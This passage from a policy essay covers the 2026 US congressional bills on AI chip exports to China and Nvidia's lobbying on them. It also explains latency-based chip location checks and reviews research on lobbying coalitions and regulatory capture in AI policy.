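Members of Congress tried again with several bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act, also sponsored by Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Before approving weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sale would not reduce American supply, a milder version of the buyers' clause in the GAIN AI Act. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and press allied countries to do the same.

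In September 2026, trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council urged congressional leaders to keep location tracking out of the defence bill. They argued that foreign customers would distrust the chips if the American government even appeared to control them. The council's members include Nvidia and its closest American competitor, AMD, as well as OpenAI and Google. AMD also sells AI chips to China under licence, so its interest is much the same as Nvidia's. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the bills.

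Nvidia's interest and its association's position may differ on the MATCH Act. Huawei needs foreign machines to make chips that compete with Nvidia's, so the bill's limits on those machines would raise a rival's costs. Toolmakers such as ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, have the most to lose. Yet the association, which represents toolmakers' customers and many other companies besides Nvidia, opposed this bill too.

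Among leading AI developers, Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's opposition. It would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors and less competition for chips, but so would OpenAI, which belongs to an association that lobbied against the bills. Membership does not prove that OpenAI agrees with every letter the association sends. Commercial interest might explain Anthropic's position, but not why the two companies ended up on different sides.

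The politics changed in November because of a scandal that had little to do with profits. Huang resigned after reports that he had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. American authorities also suspect the former executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" for limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Support was already broad, since a House committee had approved a version of the tracking bill 42 to 0 in March, but the scandal gave leaders a reason to act on it.

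On 30 November, the day before Huang faced House investigators, Nvidia said it had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips could go to countries of concern. It also supported codifying new limits on remote access. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called this a shift from the company's past opposition.

The shift cost Nvidia less than it would have a year earlier. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. That equals about 4% of its total revenue in the same quarter of 2025, and the company has grown since. Like DuPont in 1986, Nvidia also faced rules that looked increasingly likely, so it had more to gain from influencing their details than from opposing the rules.

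Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said the company had complied with the law, and he still wanted permission to sell older chips abroad, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

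That day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add three chip bills to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could service some machines in China with American permission. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The White House had helped remove the GAIN AI Act at this stage a year earlier, but Trump will find it hard to veto a bill that funds the military.

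### How to check where a chip is

Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, relies on data that servers report about themselves and on how long signals take to reach them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within a millisecond, the signal can have travelled at most 200 kilometres round trip, so the chip must be within 100 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also needs a secret digital key so that another chip in Singapore can't answer for it.

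Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighboring warehouses.

Nvidia has said it will require "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool outside the United States, but it has not given a start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, while Nvidia sells millions a year. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might refuse it.

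Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip. A Chinese developer can rent chips that stay in Malaysia and use them remotely. Huang said that such users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers". The AI OVERWATCH Act therefore also covers remote access.

Safety campaigners could use the same technology to verify an international agreement on AI, but it would also have to cover the American data centres where companies train many of the most capable models. The current proposals track only chips shipped abroad, which makes sense for catching smugglers. Once chipmakers have built the feature, though, extending it to domestic data centres would be much easier than starting from nothing.

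### Why Nvidia opposes state AI laws

On his visit to Washington in December 2025, Huang also argued against state AI laws. He said state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and "create a national security concern", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill, as Huang wanted, but it also left out the federal preemption of state AI laws that he supported.

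State laws such as SB 53 regulate AI models and place no requirements on chipmakers. But slower AI development would reduce Nvidia's sales, just as less baking would reduce butter sales in Stigler's example. Nvidia has also invested in AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and releases its own models.

The frontier laws now in force hardly threaten those sales. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on chips and $20 million on complying with state laws. Compliance costs a thousandth as much as the chips, too little to change how many the developer buys. But if a law made the developer postpone its next training run for a year, Nvidia might wait a year for much of the $20 billion. No state has passed such a law, so Nvidia's opposition makes more sense as an attempt to prevent future limits on training. It may also fear that rules on automated decisions will discourage ordinary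 businesses from using AI.

Opposing state laws may also have helped Nvidia politically, because the administration wanted to preempt those laws and Nvidia needed its help with export licences. No public evidence shows that Huang traded his opposition for that help, and he would have had reason to oppose state laws anyway.

### What could change a chipmaker's interest

Nvidia has already been paid by the time someone smuggles one of its chips, so it has little direct incentive to prevent smuggling. If it earns $15,000 on a chip and the government detects one smuggled chip in ten, a fine would have to exceed $150,000 per detected chip before the expected penalty outweighed the profit. Such a fine could be unfair to a company that had checked its customers properly, but a lower fine for companies that verified locations would reward those checks.

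Customers could also pay for verification. Nvidia gives its tool away, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so the company's reward is mainly political. A cloud company would have reason to pay if verified chips qualified for faster export licences, cheaper insurance or government contracts. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia has already created one commercial incentive by making monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in the region.

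Faster licences would probably have the largest effect. If verification cost $50 a chip, adding it to 100,000 chips would cost $5 million, while selling those chips at $30,000 each would bring in $3 billion. A chipmaker that needed verification to sell them in the Gulf or Southeast Asia would want the feature to work and governments to trust it.

Some rules on models could also increase demand for chips. If developers had to run a second model to monitor the first, and this used 10% more computing power, they would need roughly 10% more chips for that work. Nvidia could gain from such a requirement but not from a limit on training.

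A chipmaker that profits from verification might try to shape the rule to disadvantage its competitors. If the Commerce Department required Nvidia's own system, AMD would have to license it or spend years building something compatible. The department could avoid this by specifying only how accurate and secure a location check must be.

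## What studies of many lobbying coalitions found

Airbags, scrubbers and the ozone treaty are poor evidence of how often mixed coalitions succeed, since people remember them mostly because they succeeded. Suppose mixed coalitions try to pass a law 100 times and win 20 times, while single-industry coalitions try 50 times and also win 20 times. A book about the 40 wins would cover 20 of each kind, even though single-industry coalitions won twice as often.

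Researchers also can't observe what law would have passed without a particular ally. If the coal producers had stayed with the utilities in 1977, Congress might have passed a better law or none at all. Political scientists try to reduce both problems by comparing the results of many coalitions, including those that lost.

*Lobbying and policy change* (2009), by Baumgartner and colleagues, examined 98 issues in American politics and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. When advocates succeeded, the change was usually large. Baumgartner and Christine Mahoney later found in the same data that the side with more money from political action committees, which collect campaign donations, won only half the time. Coalitions that included government officials did better. The defeat of the 2025 moratorium, which state attorneys general opposed, fits this pattern, though officials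 may also prefer to join campaigns they expect to win.

### Getting a bill considered

Most bills in Congress die because a committee never takes them up. Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) collected organisations' positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and found that committees were more likely to consider bills with supporters from many different industries and causes. Neither a long list of similar supporters nor large campaign contributions made consideration more likely.

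Lorenz argues that committee leaders don't want to waste time on a bill that can't pass. If hospitals, unions and retailers all support it, the leaders learn that few powerful groups are likely to fight it. The pattern was stronger for the majority party's bills and when the two parties shared control of the government, which is when this information is most useful.

The study measures committee attention, which is only an early step toward a bill becoming law. It also doesn't establish that varied support causes that attention. Varied supporters may join because they can see that a bill will probably pass. According to Lorenz, a varied coalition helps by informing committee leaders, so a safety group that recruits one unlikely ally for a hopeless bill may gain very little.

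### Changing the text of a rule

Two early studies of lobbying coalitions, from 2004 and 2006, found that working in a coalition made no difference to success or was associated with less success. Later researchers asked which coalitions did well. Federal agencies write the detailed rules under most American laws, and they have to invite public comments first. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced these rules when their members agreed on a position and some of them could supply technical information. This finding is hard to interpret because groups find it easier to agree on a modest request, which an agency might have granted anyway.

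In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined comments that several organisations had co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies were more likely to favour recommendations from coalitions that contained different types of organisation, but showed no such preference for bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. An adopted recommendation is good evidence that the rule's text moved towards what a coalition wanted, but the agency may already have been planning the change.

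The White House reviews important rules before agencies issue them, which gives lobbyists another chance to influence them. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to them. They used a selection model, a statistical method for cases that don't enter a sample at random. Even so, lobbying may not have caused the changes, because a controversial rule is likely both to attract lobbyists and to need rewriting.

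The number of signatures on a letter is a poor guide to how many interests support it. In *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, Devin Judge-Lord hand-coded whether each coalition lobbying on a random sample of federal rules got what it sought. He counts coalitions because a few large national advocacy groups organise almost all mass participation in rulemaking. By the same reasoning, the letter that more than 250 organisations signed against federal preemption in November 2025 may represent far fewer than 250 independent decisions to lobby.

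### Winning

The study closest to the question of mixed coalitions is *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019). Junk compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured whether each coalition got the policy it wanted. Junk was interested in "strange bedfellows", such as a business association and a campaign group on the same side.

More varied coalitions won more often than uniform ones on issues that many groups were lobbying on, but less often on issues that attracted few lobbyists. Junk's explanation is that variety has drawbacks as well as benefits, because members have to agree on a position and each risks its reputation by appearing with the others. When many groups are lobbying, politicians worry more about choosing a policy without broad support, and members have more reason to overcome their differences. When few are,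 politicians have less need of a broad coalition, but its members still have trouble working together.

The result is based on only 122 coalitions, split between crowded and quiet issues, so it is worth repeating on a larger sample. A coalition that got what it wanted also did not necessarily cause the outcome, since it may have asked for what the government already intended to do.

If the pattern holds in the United States, an alliance with landlords or insurers should help safety campaigners most in fights like the one over the moratorium, which drew in hundreds of organisations. It may hurt them in a fight over an obscure technical standard. Yet Yandle would expect bootleggers to do best on obscure standards, because few other people read them.

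None of these studies tests the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory directly. They sort supporters by industry or type of organisation, so a coalition of banks, hospitals and farmers may count as varied even if all its members are after money. They also don't measure whether the resulting law reduced a hazard, so a coalition that passed a useless rule is still recorded as a winner.

### Who gained from workplace and pollution rules

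Other studies look at who profited from safety rules after they took effect. *Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1987) covers rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978.

They expected the burden to be uneven because some firms can comply more cheaply, for example where a union has already made the plant safer, and because regulators may enforce a rule more strictly against some firms than others. OSHA inspected small and non-union workplaces more intensively per worker. It also inspected workplaces in the South and West more intensively than those in the "Frostbelt" of the Northeast and Midwest. EPA's tighter standards for new plants and for regions with clean air also fell mostly on the South and West. Pashigian, in *How Large and Small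 Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation*, had pointed out that small plants might instead benefit if inspectors visited them less often.

Bartel and Thomas estimated how the effect of regulation on pay varied with an industry's average plant size, the percentage of its workers in unions and the percentage of its jobs in the Frostbelt:

effect = −12.39 + 0.0345 × plant size + 0.0917 × union % + 0.1526 × Frostbelt %

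The negative first term is the direct cost of regulation, and the other terms are advantages over competitors. For an industry with average plant size (111 workers) and average union coverage (44%), the total is about −4.5 if none of its jobs are in the Frostbelt and about +9.9 if 94% are. At the average level of regulation, these totals mean that pay was roughly 1.7% lower in the southern and western industry, and 3.7% higher in the northern one, than it would have been without the rules.

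On average, the rules slightly reduced manufacturing profits. Industries with no union members lost the equivalent of almost 8% of their return on assets, while the most unionised gained about 5%. Bartel and Thomas were surprised that unions mattered so much and plant size so little. They suspected that workers had taken much of the gain in higher wages. They also called their profit data "admittedly inferior" and preferred the results on pay.

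The evidence is less direct than the word "predation" implies. The data cover whole industries, so they can't show one firm taking business from another. Bartel and Thomas had no good figures for what workplace rules cost, so they used the fines that OSHA imposed in 22 states. They also admitted that a complete case for predation would need to show that the rules harmed the public on balance, which they did not test. Bartel and Thomas (1982), in *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries*, had found that inspections reduced injuries slightly, with a 10% increase in inspections cutting lost workdays by about 0.4%.

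Thomas reported in 1990 that food and drug regulation gave large firms a similar advantage. The 1985 paper concluded that firms "can" use regulation as a predatory device, but its published version said that regulation "indeed is utilized" this way. The main later criticism comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), who quote the stronger wording in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* and object that a correlation between rules and profits doesn't show why anyone wrote the rules. They blame this inference on Stigler, who had advised economists to deduce a law's true purpose from its effects.

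The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped seeking changes to the workplace limit on cotton dust once they had met it, and presumed that they valued the limit as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss again object that a rule can also last because the public likes it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

### Who lobbies on AI

The number of companies and organisations that reported lobbying the US government on AI rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025. For the Public Citizen study *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people had lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The number who mentioned data centres rose from 68 to 406.

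Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82%. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the other 1,094. Software and services companies had 1,448, about 29% of the corporate total, followed by media and entertainment with 434 and financial services with 382. The US Chamber of Commerce employed the most AI lobbyists (91), ahead of Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Nvidia, Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28.

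These figures confirm that most corporate lobbying on AI comes from outside the software industry, but the categories can mislead. "Media and entertainment" includes Meta and Google as well as News Corp and Netflix, so it combines companies that want to train models on other people's work with companies that want to be paid when their work is used. A lobbyist who spent one afternoon on AI counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, and the totals don't show which side anyone took.

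Income from AI lobbying reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, with large technology companies in the lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Federal preemption of state AI rules was one of the main subjects of lobbying that year.

### What it takes to prove capture

Critics of an industry's influence often say that it has captured its regulator. Carpenter and Moss use "capture" only for cases in which an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, an analyst must define the public interest in a way that others could disprove, then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that shift.

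Motive alone does not prove that an industry has captured its regulator. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because he thought it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to favour the railways.

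Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, an industry reduces a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. They call it "corrosive capture" when companies weaken regulation or its enforcement. Critics who recommend abolishing a rule because they found some industry influence have assumed strong capture without showing it.

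The standard may be too strict. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and says that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could enter the American market, but they think the proof is incomplete even there. They accept that their test will miss some real capture, but think false accusations are the more common mistake.

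Tanglis and O'Grady claim corrosive capture when they write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". They cite polls in which most people want AI regulated, and harms such as chatbots' involvement in suicides. This evidence supports regulation in general, but a definition of the public interest would have to be more specific for anyone to dispute it. One example is the claim that compulsory testing before release would prevent more harm than it caused.

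They also need to show that lobbying affected policy. Congress had passed no significant AI regulation in 2022 either, when there were 1,332 AI lobbyists instead of 3,570. Without a law that lobbyists weakened, the claim depends on their having blocked one that Congress would otherwise have passed. The best evidence of that would be a bill that had enough votes until companies began to lobby against it. The arrival of ChatGPT could also explain the increases in both lobbying and bills.

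The evidence that companies intended this result is even weaker. The count includes every company that mentioned AI, whether it wanted weaker rules, stricter ones or a government contract. When large technology companies pressed for a common goal, the moratorium on state laws, the Senate rejected it. Most bills in Congress fail, so its inaction on AI needs no special explanation. Tanglis and O'Grady may still be right that lobbying delayed regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that.

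The R Street Institute makes the opposite accusation, that AI safety rules would serve the large developers, but its case has a similar gap. It argues that when companies and sincere campaigners support the same rules, the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for them directly. This argument doesn't require proof of intent, which Carpenter and Moss consider essential.

The defeat of the GAIN AI Act comes closer to meeting their standard, because Nvidia openly opposed a specific provision and Congress then dropped it. It would still be hard to show how much Nvidia contributed to the defeat, since the administration had its own reasons to want chip exports. People also disagree about whether the defeat harmed the public.
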